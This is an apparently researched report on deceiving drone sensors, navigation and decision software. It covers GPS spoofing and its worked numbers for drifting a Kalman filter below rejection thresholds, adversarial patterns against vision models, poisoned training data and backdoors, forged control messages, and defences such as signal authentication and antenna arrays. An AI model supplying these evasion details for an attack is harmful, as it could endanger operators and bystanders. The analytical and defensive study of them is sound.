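# Deceiving the perception, navigation and decision software of unmanned systems

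## How unmanned systems sense, navigate and decide, and where false information enters

An unmanned system is a vehicle or robot in the air, on land or at sea with no person aboard. A pilot may steer it over a radio link, its own software may steer it, or the two may share the work. In every case, steering depends on information from sensors, radio links and software. In *The Role of Information Technology*, a textbook chapter on countering drones, Ryan describes a drone at its most abstract as an information-processing system and notes that only its housing might contain no information technology.

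An adversary can exploit that dependence with an information attack, which works only through the signals, images, text, data or code that a system receives. A counterfeit satellite signal can send a drone to the wrong place, and an altered software update can give the attacker control of the whole machine. Many makers build on the same few autopilots and vision models, so an attack that works on one vehicle may work on thousands.

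### One reading, from sensor to motor

A small delivery drone is flying due north along a straight route. It carries an inertial measurement unit (accelerometers and gyroscopes that measure its motion many times a second), a barometer for height, a compass, a camera, and a receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as GPS, Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS. The receiver now reports a position two metres east of the route.

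The receiver's position report goes first to the state estimator, the software that combines sensor readings into one estimate of position, speed and attitude (how the vehicle is tilted and turned). The estimator in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, also estimates the errors of the vehicle's gyroscopes. A planner compares the estimate with the stored route and calculates that the drone is too far east. The flight controller converts the difference into a tilt to the west, and the motors change speed to produce that tilt. Soon the drone has moved about two metres west, and the estimate places it back on the route. This is correct if the receiver's report was true, but if the report was false, the drone has just left its route. The planner and flight controller cannot detect the error because the estimate is their only source for position.

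In parallel, a perception model, usually a neural network, turns each camera frame into labelled objects such as "person" or "landing pad", and the planner steers around them, follows them or, in a weapon, flies into them. On some drones the camera also helps to measure the vehicle's own motion, which the estimator can compare with satellite data. But *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones use GPS as their sole navigation source for following waypoints, staying inside permitted areas and returning home.

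Designers can choose some of a drone's responses before a flight and have the software trigger them when certain conditions occur. Ryan treats this as both the source of a drone's speed and a point of vulnerability. Anyone who can create those conditions can trigger the response. A common example is the loss of the control link, which makes the drone hover, fly home or land, depending on how its owner has configured the autopilot.

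### The Kalman filter and its threshold

Inertial sensors are fast, but their small errors add up, so that a position worked out from them alone wanders further from the truth every second. Satellite positions arrive more slowly and scatter by a few metres, but the scatter does not accumulate. The usual method for combining the two is the Kalman filter, and most autopilots run a version of it. It repeats three steps. It predicts where the vehicle should be now, from the last estimate and the motion since. It subtracts that prediction from the new sensor reading; the difference is the innovation. Then it corrects the prediction by a fraction of the innovation. In one line:

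*x* = *p* + *K* (*z* − *p*)

Here *p* is the prediction, *z* the reading, *z* − *p* the innovation and *x* the new estimate. The gain *K* lies between 0 and 1 in this simple case, and it is large when the estimated uncertainty of the reading is smaller than that of the prediction. Real filters track many quantities at once, and a sensor may not measure any of them directly, so the software first calculates what the sensor should show. *Innovation / Measurement Error*, from OpenIMU's documentation of an inertial navigation system, defines the innovation in this general form, as the measurement minus the predicted measurement.

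A measurement of one quantity can also correct the estimates of others. *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, from ArduPilot, another large open-source autopilot project, explains that GPS positions help to correct velocity, angles and gyroscope error as well as position. This is a great strength of the method in normal flight, but it also means that a false position introduces errors into those other estimates.

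Filters discard any reading whose innovation exceeds a threshold, because a reading that far from the prediction is probably a fault. Suppose, for example, that new positions arrive once a second, that *K* is 0.2, that the threshold is 5 metres and that the inertial sensors measure speed perfectly. An attacker who wants the drone to accept a position 50 metres east of the true one can shift the counterfeit position by the full 50 metres at once, or by half a metre each second.

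| Attack | Elapsed time | Counterfeit offset | Innovation | Outcome | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 1 s | 50 m | 50 m | rejected | 0 m |
| Drift | 1 s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | accepted | 0.1 m |
| Drift | 10 s | 5 m | 2.2 m | accepted | 3.2 m |
| Drift | 100 s | 50 m | 2.5 m | accepted | 48 m |

The drift succeeds because each accepted reading shifts the next prediction in the same direction. The innovation levels off at 2.5 metres because at that size the correction (0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 metres a second) matches the speed of the attacker's drift. After 100 seconds the estimate is 48 metres too far east, so a drone that has kept its estimate on the planned line is actually 48 metres west of it. An attack small or slow enough to stay below an alarm threshold is called a stealthy attack.

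Tightening the threshold helps only to a limited extent. A limit of 2 metres would catch this drift, but the attacker could use a slower one, and the filter would also reject genuine readings disturbed by buildings or gusts of wind. The example lacks a position reference that does not depend on satellite signals, such as a surveyed radio beacon or a recognised landmark.

Working autopilots follow the same pattern with more checks. The log guide in ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, which covers an older version of its filter, expresses each innovation as a ratio to the maximum the filter allows. The filter uses readings with a ratio below 1 and rejects those above 1. In flight with good sensors, the ratio is typically below 0.3. In the drift example, the ratio settles at 0.5, so the filter would still use the reading, though a careful person checking the log afterwards might find the ratio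 odd.

According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the filter ignores a GPS position that falls outside the statistical limit and also checks GPS velocity, but if the disagreement lasts long enough (usually about 7 seconds), it resets its own position and velocity to the GPS values. This is sensible because inertial and compass errors grow, and a filter that permanently rejected GPS after one bad spell could let those errors crash the aircraft. But the rule was designed for faults, which tend to pass, and it offers much less protection against an opponent who keeps transmitting false signals.

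### Information attacks, jamming and physical force

Ryan divides the ways of countering a drone into physical and virtual interference. Shooting a drone down ends its mission, but the owner knows at once what happened. A subtler opponent might shift the drone's working area slightly, and the owner may never find out.

Jamming covers a signal with noise so that the receiver gets nothing usable, while spoofing sends a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. When a receiver is jammed, it reports that it has lost its position, and the drone falls back on inertial sensors or runs its lost-signal routine. Spoofing instead makes the receiver report a false position as good. Only spoofing is an information attack in the sense used here, because jamming gives the vehicle no content to act on. The distinction is not strict, since losing the signal can itself trigger a response that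 the designers fixed in advance. Usage also varies. Sharifi and colleagues class transmitters that imitate valid messages as "deceptive" jammers, but these are spoofers by the definitions above.

Ryan's examples of attacks on a drone's internals include a focused beam of radio energy strong enough to disrupt or disable the electronics. This is a form of physical force because the beam overloads circuits, so checking the content of messages would not stop it. The survey judges spread-spectrum radio, which spreads a transmission over time, frequency or code, to be highly suitable for protecting small drones against jamming. It keeps a link open under noise, but does not by itself establish that a message arriving over the link is true.

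### Six places where false information enters

Faking satellite signals requires the least of an attacker. He needs a transmitter within radio range and a rough idea of where the target is, but no contact with the drone, its owner or its maker. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a counterfeit can pass for the original.

The other sensors (gyroscopes, accelerometers, compasses, and laser and radar rangefinders) respond to sound, light, magnetic fields or radio energy, which an attacker can try to supply. The attacker usually has to be much closer than for satellite signals and needs to know which components the drone carries, because what disturbs one component may not disturb another.

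To deceive a drone's vision model, attackers need only place an adversarial pattern (an image computed to make the model give a wrong output) in front of the camera or, if the model can read text, a written sign. Getting knowledge of the model is harder. In a white-box attack, they have the model's internals and can compute how each change to the image changes the output. In a black-box attack, they lack the internals and must either test many images against the running system or build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers, or also works on the target. Attackers can learn more about the target if it uses a popular published model. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a February 2026 demonstration by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, whose aircraft ran YOLOv8 Nano, an object-detection model that anyone can download.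 If the builders retrained it on their own pictures, outsiders no longer have the exact internals, but they can still develop attacks on the similar public version.

Messages reach a drone from its operator, from other vehicles and from traffic services. To forge one, an attacker must be within radio range or on the network, and must either find a link without authentication or obtain a valid key. Unprotected links are fairly common. Sharifi and colleagues call Remote ID, the identity and position broadcast that United States rules require, highly unsecured. They also cite Rodday and colleagues, who injected control commands into a drone over a Wi-Fi link with an encryption scheme long known to be weak. One defense is signing, in which the sender attaches a cryptographic tag that only a holder of the key can produce. *Community Update*, a spring 2026 slide deck by Roche, general manager of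 the foundation behind PX4, lists signing for MAVLink, the common drone message protocol, among the features of the coming version 1.18. A signature shows only that the sender holds the key, so a captured drone can still send false messages with valid signatures.

Corrupting the training data is a slower route. An attacker must get false examples into a perception model's training data, either by gaining access to the dataset or by controlling what the cameras record in the field. The model may then carry a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Battlefield models need frequent retraining, which gives attackers more opportunities. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that onboard target recognition needs continuous real-world data to stay accurate as opponents change their methods of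 evasion. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* describes Scaleout's design, in which frontline devices send selected updates to computers at platoon or company level. These computers retrain the models on material from several sources and return new versions, perhaps several in a day. Such rapid retraining helps the models keep up with an enemy but leaves little time to inspect the new data.

The vehicle's firmware (the software stored on it) and the servers that distribute firmware updates are the hardest for an attacker to compromise. The attacker needs a flaw that lets them install code over a communication channel, access to the supply chain before delivery, or control of the manufacturer's build and update system. They can then replace the state estimator instead of deceiving it.

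Entry points further down this list are generally harder for an attacker to access, but they affect more vehicles. A counterfeit satellite signal affects the vehicles within range of one transmitter, while a corrupted update affects every vehicle that installs it, wherever it is.

### Why shared software matters

If each of 100 drones has a 0.01 chance of failing on a given mission, and the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But if all 100 run the same software, and there is a 0.01 chance that an opponent has found a flaw he can exploit on every drone, the chance of losing the whole fleet is 0.01. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many units fail together because they share a component.

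The average loss is one drone per mission in both cases, so the owner could not tell them apart from average losses. With independent failures, about 63 percent of missions lose at least one drone and almost none lose more than a handful. With the shared flaw, 99 percent of missions lose nothing and the remaining 1 percent lose everything. Splitting the fleet evenly between two unrelated software systems, each with its own 0.01 chance of failure, cuts the chance of total loss to 0.0001 but roughly doubles the chance of losing at least half.

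This arithmetic leaves out several things. A shared flaw makes every unit fail only if the attacker can reach them all, and a printed pattern affects only drones that see it. Settings and versions also differ between vehicles with the same autopilot. Nor is the 0.01 fixed. Attackers gain more from finding flaws in widely used software, which pushes the figure up, but such software also gets more testing than a small company could afford alone, which pushes it down. The Dronecode Foundation's *2025 Annual Report* says that over 85 test flights before the release of PX4 version 1.16 exposed faults in precision landing and GPS handling. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the flaw. Test flights find bugs that make drones misbehave in ordinary use, but any number of flights can miss a weakness that appears only under attack.

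### How much unmanned systems share in 2026

PX4 runs on more than 110 circuit boards from over 40 manufacturers, by the Dronecode Foundation's count, and can control ground rovers and underwater vehicles as well as drones. Roche's figure of over 1 million drones covers all of the foundation's standards together, not PX4 alone. ArduPilot offers one autopilot for copters, aeroplanes, ground vehicles and submarines, but its home page gives no count of installations. *Company profile*, on the company-profile site Kustiq, puts the number at over 1 million vehicles, which deserves little weight without support from the project. There is better evidence that ArduPilot was used in Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air force planes. It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* points out that videos of the attack show the operators used it to set flight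 paths.

Some commercial software is built on the open projects. Auterion, whose chief executive Lorenz Meier created PX4, made 39 percent of all contributions to PX4 in 2025 and sells its own version in a small computer called Skynode S. McNabb (2025) reported in *Auterion Announces New Drone Swarm Strike AI* that a software upgrade could let any drone with the company's operating system join a coordinated swarm, whoever built it. In August 2026 Bloomberg watched Auterion's technology in use at a farm in Maryland. According to an account of Bloomberg's report by RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, an operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each of five quadcopters a part of it, and the drones then flew themselves into its side with charges of chalk. Bloomberg counted at least seven armed forces among Auterion's customers, and Meier told Bloomberg that drones with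 the company's support had carried out about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, which is the company's own figure.

Assodigitale's *Ucraina, accordo da 100 milioni per dotare 50.000 droni di IA* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports a $100 million contract for Auterion to equip 50,000 Ukrainian Shrike attack drones with AI kits. The operator selects a target up to about half a mile away, and the software then follows it through the drone's main camera, without GPS and if necessary without a radio link. False information therefore can't enter through satellite signals or the control link during the last stretch of the flight, which is much of the reason for buying the software. The contract also makes all 50,000 drones depend on the same tracking software, and the kits accept updates.

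The two sides also use some of the same hardware. Scaleout's February demonstration ran on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a board that hobbyists can buy. Ukrainian officials found a computer in the wreckage of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and Nvidia identified it as one of its Jetson Orin modules (Yildirim, 2026, *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*). A flaw in the module's firmware could affect both sides, but whether a printed pattern deceives a drone depends on the vision model it runs.

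## Capturing one aircraft with counterfeit satellite signals

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a CIA surveillance drone, with little damage except to its undercarriage. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, recount an Iranian engineer's explanation from an interview. He said the Iranians jammed the drone's radio links to its American operators, which made it switch to an automatic mode and fly home by GPS alone. By his account, they then spoofed the GPS signals, and the drone landed in Iran as if it were arriving at its base in Afghanistan.

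Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". The drone should have been using military GPS, which relies on secret codes and is extremely hard to forge. Some experts speculated that if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian GPS, the Iranians could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civilian ones. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a fallback. The drone's good condition fits the engineer's story, but it would also fit a fault after which the drone came down more or less by itself. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, the fear of spoofing was "underscored — but not proven" by the incident, and that still seems right. But the incident raised the question of how hard it is to spoof a drone that navigates by civilian GPS, which researchers could test.

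### How a counterfeit takes over a receiver

Each GPS satellite repeats its own code, a fixed pattern of pulses, and adds a slow stream of data about its orbit and the time. The receiver generates the same code and slides its copy along in time until it matches the incoming signal. The size of the shift gives the signal's travel time and so the distance to the satellite, except that the receiver's clock is slightly wrong:

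*r* = *d* + *cb*

Here *r* is the measured range, *d* the true distance, *c* the speed of light and *b* the clock error. The receiver needs four satellites because it must solve for three position coordinates and *b*. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so tiny changes in arrival time move the calculated position a long way.

The civilian codes are public so that any company can build a receiver, but this also lets anyone build a transmitter that produces them. Most of the data is predictable too. An attacker picks a false position, calculates the range from there to each satellite, and delays each counterfeit signal to match. Many receivers compare the ranges from five or more satellites and raise an alarm if they do not fit a single position. This check can catch counterfeit signals with inconsistent ranges, but not signals whose ranges were all calculated from the same false position.

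The attacker must also make the receiver stop tracking the genuine signals. *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, by Psiaki and Humphreys, describes two ways to do this. The crude way is to jam the receiver until it loses the satellites, then transmit stronger counterfeits while it searches for them again. The subtle way needs a spoofer that also receives the real satellite signals, so that it can produce counterfeits that line up with them at the victim's antenna. These are at first too weak to affect the receiver. The spoofer raises their power until the receiver is tracking them, then gradually shifts their timing. The receiver never loses lock, so nothing obvious triggers an alarm.

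Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, distinguish covert capture, in which the attacker tries to avoid detection by the GPS receiver and the state estimator, from overt capture, in which the attacker does not. Evading the estimator requires a slow drift like the one in the previous section. To evade the receiver, according to *Drones in Distress* (2019), the attacker must track the target accurately and choose the power and frequency of each counterfeit signal so as not to trigger the receiver's checks on noise and loss of lock. The counterfeit signals also align with the genuine ones only around one antenna, so an attacker must tailor a covert capture to a single aircraft, whereas jamming followed by strong counterfeits can affect every receiver in range.

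Equipment has become much less of an obstacle. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build an aligned spoofer from scratch with a year of work. By June 2015 someone had published a working GPS signal simulator as free software, and Psiaki and Humphreys put the cost of a basic spoofing capability at under $5,000. That is enough for a crude attack, but an aligned one still takes expertise.

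### The White Sands test

On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the University of Texas group tested its aligned spoofer on a helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, about five feet long and 10 pounds in weight, similar to drones that police forces used. The group's Scientific American article, *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, gives its price as $80,000. The group did not modify the drone, whose state estimator combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors.

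The spoofer stood on a hilltop about 620 metres from the helicopter. Its receiving and transmitting antennas were on opposite sides of the hill, presumably so that it would not pick up its own counterfeit signals. A ground controller ordered the helicopter to hover at about 60 feet, which it did at first using only genuine signals. When the spoofer began to transmit, it captured the helicopter's receiver at once. The spoofer's operator then introduced a false velocity and a matching change of position. The helicopter's position estimate moved away from the hover point, and the flight controller responded by flying the helicopter the other way. In the last three demonstrations, the operator simulated a climb and the helicopter dropped towards the ground.

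Shepard and colleagues conclude from these flights and others at the university that the spoofer achieved short-term control in three dimensions. They mention that a safety pilot was there to stop the helicopter drifting out of control. In the abstract of their 2014 paper, Kerns and colleagues instead describe "rudimentary control" and navigation errors that made the aircraft crash. These may be different flights, or Kerns and colleagues may mean a crash that the pilot averted. Either way, the group had shown that it could capture a drone and bring it down, which is much less than flying it to a chosen landing place, as the Iranian engineer described.

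### Why the aircraft moves the opposite way

Like the delivery drone in the previous section, a hovering drone corrects a false offset by moving the same distance in the opposite direction. If the attacker shifts its reported position 10 metres east, the drone comes to rest 10 metres west of where it should be, while every position on its operator's screen looks correct.

The Hornet Mini dived at White Sands even though it ignored GPS height and measured its height only with the altimeter, which the attackers had not touched. Its state estimator used the vertical velocity from GPS to predict the next height, then corrected that prediction with the altimeter. A false climb rate pushed each prediction upwards, and the altimeter removed only part of the error.

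Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Let the helicopter hover at 18 metres, let the estimator update once a second, let each update remove a fifth of the difference between the prediction and the altimeter reading, and let the attacker add a false climb of 2 metres a second. If *e* is the error in estimated height, then each second

new *e* = 0.8 × (*e* + 2)

The error is 1.6 metres after one second and 5.4 metres after five, and it levels off at 8 metres. An autopilot that keeps the estimate at 18 metres then holds the helicopter at a real height of 10 metres. With a false climb of 5 metres a second, the error would level off at 20 metres, so the helicopter would hit the ground before the error got that large, after about eleven seconds.

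A rejection threshold could make this worse, because a large innovation can come from an error in either the reading or the prediction. In the milder case, the prediction is more than 5 metres above the altimeter reading by the fourth second. An estimator that discards readings more than 5 metres from its prediction would then lose its only accurate height measurement, and the error would grow by 2 metres every second without limit.

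### Why keeping control is harder than taking it

The hover example assumed that the offset stays at 10 metres while the drone moves, but in practice the attacker has to keep it there. All the counterfeit signals travel the same path from one antenna to the drone, so when the drone moves, they all arrive earlier or later by the same amount. The receiver treats that shared change as a change in its own clock, so it reports whatever position the attacker has encoded, wherever the drone really is.

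If the attacker encodes a fixed position 10 metres east of the hover point, the drone flies west and keeps going, because its reported position does not change. To stop it after 10 metres, the attacker must watch the drone and bring the reported position back to the hover point as the drone reaches that distance. Shepard and colleagues describe this as breaking the autopilot's feedback loop, so that the attacker has to take the autopilot's place. The attacker needs to know the drone's true position to within metres in real time, and to estimate where it is trying to go and how its controller will react. They say that making a drone spin out of control and crash "is not difficult", but that fine control is certainly difficult.

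Ten years later, in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in popular commercial drones from DJI and Autel. They built a signal generator that an operator could control with a keyboard or joystick while it transmitted, and spoofed the drones over the air in a controlled chamber. The drones were still vulnerable, but taking complete control without a crash required careful manipulation of the signals in real time, partly because the drones' software also used cameras and other navigation aids. Some of the strategies the researchers explored were general and others were specific to one drone, so an attacker who can steer one model may have to learn a different technique for another.

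Cruder attacks have been less successful against at least one recent drone. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) reports indoor and outdoor tests on a DJI Mavic 2 Pro, in which the weakness that earlier researchers had found in DJI drones appeared to be gone. The authors assume that DJI added countermeasures in a firmware update. This is consistent with the chamber results, since a drone that resists counterfeits out of step with the real satellites may still be vulnerable to signals that an operator adjusts continuously.

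### Spoofing a learned navigation policy

An attacker who only wants a crash doesn't need fine control of the drone, and obstacles make a crash easier to cause. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, studied a drone that chooses its own way around obstacles. Its policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Ten times a second, the network takes in a depth image (a picture whose pixels give distances), the distance and direction to the destination, and the drone's heading. It outputs a speed and a turn.

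The researchers see a weakness in this common design, in which one network handles both reaching the destination and avoiding collisions. The same view of an obstacle can lead to different actions depending on where the destination seems to be. Several layers condense the depth image, while the distance and direction to the destination enter later as plain numbers and, the researchers argue, have a relatively large influence on the result. GPS spoofing changes these numbers without changing the image.

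In the first version of the attack, the attacker could set the false position to any value. He also knew the policy's internals and the drone's camera image, and could search for a false position that made the policy steer into an obstacle. This worked in simulation, but it requires nearly as much knowledge as an attack on the image itself.

The more realistic version had to get past PX4's state estimator. In one simulator, the researchers fed PX4 false GPS positions and dragged its estimate away from the truth at about a metre a second without the estimator rejecting any of them. Some of the paper's figures in degrees differ by a factor of ten, but that rate fits the drift it reports, which comes to about 39 metres in 35 seconds. The researchers say such spoofing can keep PX4's test ratio below 0.2, while rejection starts at 1. Someone reading the flight log afterwards would probably see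 nothing wrong.

In a second simulator they applied this limit to the policy, allowing the attacker to shift the drone's estimated position by 0.1 metres every 0.1 seconds. The obstacle was 100 metres ahead and the destination 150 metres ahead, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to one side. The attacker now knew only the drone's true position, and pushed the estimate steadily in one direction chosen to draw the drone towards the obstacle. The drone flew around the obstacle without the attack, but hit it in both layouts when attacked, although the depth image was accurate throughout.

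This is evidence that the attack can work, but it doesn't show that it usually does. The researchers never ran PX4 and the policy together, used no radio or real drone, and reported only a few plotted flight paths, with no success rate over repeated trials. They also trained the policy themselves. They did not test what seems an obvious remedy, a separate rule that stops the drone whenever the depth image shows something too close, whatever the destination. The study adds to White Sands by showing that a camera does not necessarily protect a drone from false positions. Whether it does depends on how the software combines the camera images with the position data.

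### Checks on power, clocks and motion

A receiver can check for counterfeit signals without any change to the satellites. The simplest check is to measure the total power at the antenna, which rises when a counterfeit overwhelms the genuine signal. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the counterfeit only slightly stronger than the genuine signal. But the two signals then overlap at similar strength while the attacker pulls them apart, and the receiver can check for the resulting distortion in the match between the incoming code and its own copy. Psiaki and Humphreys recommend using both checks together, because avoiding one exposes the attacker to the other.

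The distortion check has two drawbacks. Signals that bounce off buildings produce similar distortions, so a strict setting gives false alarms, particularly on a moving vehicle. The distortion also disappears once the counterfeits no longer overlap the genuine signals. A receiver that misses the takeover can still search for a second copy of each satellite's signal, but this takes a lot of computation and fails if the counterfeits are strong enough to mask the originals.

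Other checks test whether the reported motion is physically possible. In one test on a yacht that could not exceed 16 knots, the crew noticed when the spoofed speed rose above 900 knots and the spoofed altitude fell to 23 kilometres below sea level. Inertial sensors allow much tighter limits. The receiver's clock offers a similar check, because a given type of clock can drift only so fast. An attacker can pass both checks by changing the counterfeit signals slowly enough, and in the PX4 simulation even fairly fast changes passed. In 2026, Sharifi and colleagues still listed spoofing detection that combines satellite and inertial data on low-cost autopilots as a subject for future research.

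### Authentication, and why replay gets past it

Cryptography addresses the underlying weakness, that anyone can produce a civilian signal. In navigation message authentication, the satellites add unpredictable bits to their data that only the system's operators can generate but any receiver can check. Europe's Galileo programme was leaning towards such a scheme when Psiaki and Humphreys wrote, around 2016. Its operators declared the result, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), operational in July 2025. Galileo satellites send short tags with the data and release the key for checking them about half a minute later, too late for an attacker to forge tags with it. A receiver needs suitable software to use OSNMA. It also needs to know the approximate time from another source, because otherwise it could accept old data with tags that an attacker had made from a key already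 released.

In simulation, PX4 tolerated spoofing that pulled a drone off course at one metre per second. At that rate, a half-minute delay in detecting the spoofing would put it 30 metres off course.

Chimera, the planned authentication scheme for civilian GPS, would protect more of the signal by signing the data and also inserting short unpredictable segments into the ranging code. A receiver would record these segments and check them when the key arrives. The US Air Force included Chimera in the experiments for NTS-3, a test satellite that went into orbit in August 2025, but the GPS satellites in regular service were not transmitting it then.

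Neither scheme by itself stops an attacker who records genuine signals and retransmits them. The retransmitted signals pass authentication, which establishes only who produced them, but the receiver calculates its position from when they arrive. In the simplest form of replay, called meaconing, the attacker receives the signals of all visible satellites with one antenna and rebroadcasts them with more power. The victim's receiver then calculates the position of the attacker's antenna. This works even on encrypted military signals, because the attacker does not need to decrypt them. Meaconing offers only limited support for the Iranian account of the RQ-170, however, because a single antenna in Iran would have given the drone a position in Iran, and the account requires one in Afghanistan.

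A better-equipped attacker can record each satellite's signal separately and delay each one by a different amount, which lets him choose the false position. If only the data bits are unpredictable, as with OSNMA, he can do this more easily by reading each new bit as it arrives and copying it onto his own counterfeit signals. Chimera's unpredictable code segments would make the copying harder because they change much faster than data bits.

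The weakness of replay is that the attacker cannot send a signal before receiving it, so the victim's clock or position must jump when the attack begins. From a hill 620 metres away, the signal takes about 2 microseconds just to travel from the attacker to the victim. Whether the receiver can detect this delay depends on its clock. If the clock's rate is known to one part in ten million, its time becomes uncertain by 0.1 microseconds for every second without satellites. After a minute of jamming, the uncertainty is 6 microseconds, which is enough to hide the delay. Authentication therefore needs a good clock and ideally a check on the beginning of each unpredictable bit, where an attacker trying to minimise the delay has to guess the bit's value and is wrong half the time.

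### Several antennas

Genuine signals come from all over the sky, while a simple spoofer sends everything from one place. A receiver with several antennas can detect this, because a signal that arrives at an angle reaches one antenna slightly before another. According to Psiaki and Humphreys, a good receiver typically measures the phase of the radio wave to about a fortieth of a cycle, or 5 millimetres for GPS. With antennas 10 centimetres apart, this fixes the direction to about 3 degrees. A two-antenna system detected spoofing in real time aboard a yacht. Unlike authentication, this method works just as well against replayed signals, since they also come from the wrong direction.

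To defeat this defence, an attacker would have to place transmitters in several directions around the target, which is expensive and awkward when the target is moving. The main drawback is that the extra antennas and electronics add cost, weight and power consumption to the drone. Sharifi and colleagues, discussing antenna arrays as a defence against jamming, judge them unsuitable for small drones.

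Psiaki and Humphreys rated 13 defences against 13 attacks. These are expert judgements and not measured detection rates. A selection shows how differently the defences fail:

| Defence | Simulator out of step with the satellites | Aligned spoofer | Aligned spoofer that copies unpredictable bits | Simple replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and sudden signal jumps | high | low | low | medium |
| Clock and motion drift | high | medium | medium | medium |
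| Message authentication alone | high | high | low | low |
| Message authentication with power, drift and copied-bit checks | high | high | high | medium |
| Fully encrypted military-type code | high | high | medium | low |
| Several antennas | high | high | high | high |

### After the alarm

All these ratings concern detection, but a drone that has detected spoofing still has to navigate. It can sometimes recover its true position from the genuine signals beneath the counterfeit ones. *SemperFi* (2021) presents a GPS receiver for drones that is meant to remove the spoofer's signal. But Psiaki and Humphreys point out that no receiver can recover the satellite signals if the attacker drowns them out, which isn't difficult, or manages the harder task of cancelling them exactly. The drone is then no better off than under jamming, and it can't rely on a return-home routine that needs GPS.

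Shepard and colleagues therefore called for drones that could detect spoofing and fly without GPS. They proposed requiring non-recreational civil drones above 18 pounds to pass four standard spoofing scenarios in a laboratory, either by detecting the attack or by being unaffected by it. The weight threshold would have exempted the 10-pound helicopter they forced down at White Sands.

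## Counterfeit satellite signals across the Ukraine war and the Baltic region

The White Sands spoofer misled one helicopter whose position the spoofer's operators knew. In the war in Ukraine, both sides transmit counterfeit satellite signals over whole regions to protect cities, ports and bases from drones they cannot track individually. A counterfeit aligned with the genuine signals at a single antenna would not work across a region, so they use the cruder method of jamming and then transmitting strong counterfeits. *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of a report in The Telegraph, describes how Russia uses this method against Ukrainian drones.

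In the simplest form of spoofing, every receiver that accepts the counterfeit signal calculates the same position. Two drones 100 kilometres apart may both calculate that they are east of their targets and fly west, so the spoofer's operator can push many drones in one direction without tracking any of them. Steering one into a particular building would require the constant adjustment described in the previous section.

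### Thirty-six antennas in Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a heavily militarised Russian exclave on the Baltic coast between Lithuania and Poland. In May 2026 Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas there, up from three in early 2025, and that they could falsify GPS up to 450 kilometres away. According to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), he said the interference began occasionally around the time of the 2023 NATO summit in Vilnius and was now permanent. Russia's government denies interfering with navigation in Europe and calls the accusations a Western smear.

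The starting figure is uncertain. The Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications, using the same regulator's data, reports at least five sources of interference in March 2025 and 31 by October. The two series may count different things, since a source of interference is not necessarily a spoofing antenna. In both, the number exceeds 30 within little more than a year.

Sytas added in a later version of the Reuters story that the regulator had estimated the 450 kilometres from disturbances in ADS-B, the system airliners use to broadcast their positions. An airliner normally gets its position from its satellite receiver. If the receiver accepts a counterfeit signal, the aircraft broadcasts a false position. If the receiver loses the satellites, the broadcast carries a poor accuracy rating or no position at all. The regulator can map the affected area by plotting where these disturbances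 begin and end, without going near a transmitter.

The method has a limit that matters for drones. Satellite-navigation frequencies travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a distant transmitter from a low receiver. A standard approximation for the greatest distance is

*d* = 4.1 × (√*a* + √*h*)

where *d* is in kilometres and *a* and *h* are the heights of the antenna and the receiver in metres. For a 30-metre antenna and an airliner at 11,000 metres, *d* is about 450 kilometres. For a drone at 500 metres it is about 115. The regulator's figure is therefore believable for airliners, but it says very little about drones that fly low or phones on the ground. Alexander Litreev, a cybersecurity expert who spoke to The Insider, likewise called the estimate "quite realistic" and doubted that the signals would reach street level in Riga through hills, buildings and forests.

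ADS-B data also show where aircraft suffer interference but do not identify its source. Other evidence points to Kaliningrad. The Insider reports that in July 2025 Polish researchers traced interference to two military sites there, both close to known electronic warfare units. The origin is less clear elsewhere. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) describes a map for 3 November 2026, also built from aircraft data, with interference along almost the whole eastern edge of NATO. Some of the affected areas border Ukraine, which runs powerful transmitters of its own.

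### Airliners, ships and the ICAO resolution

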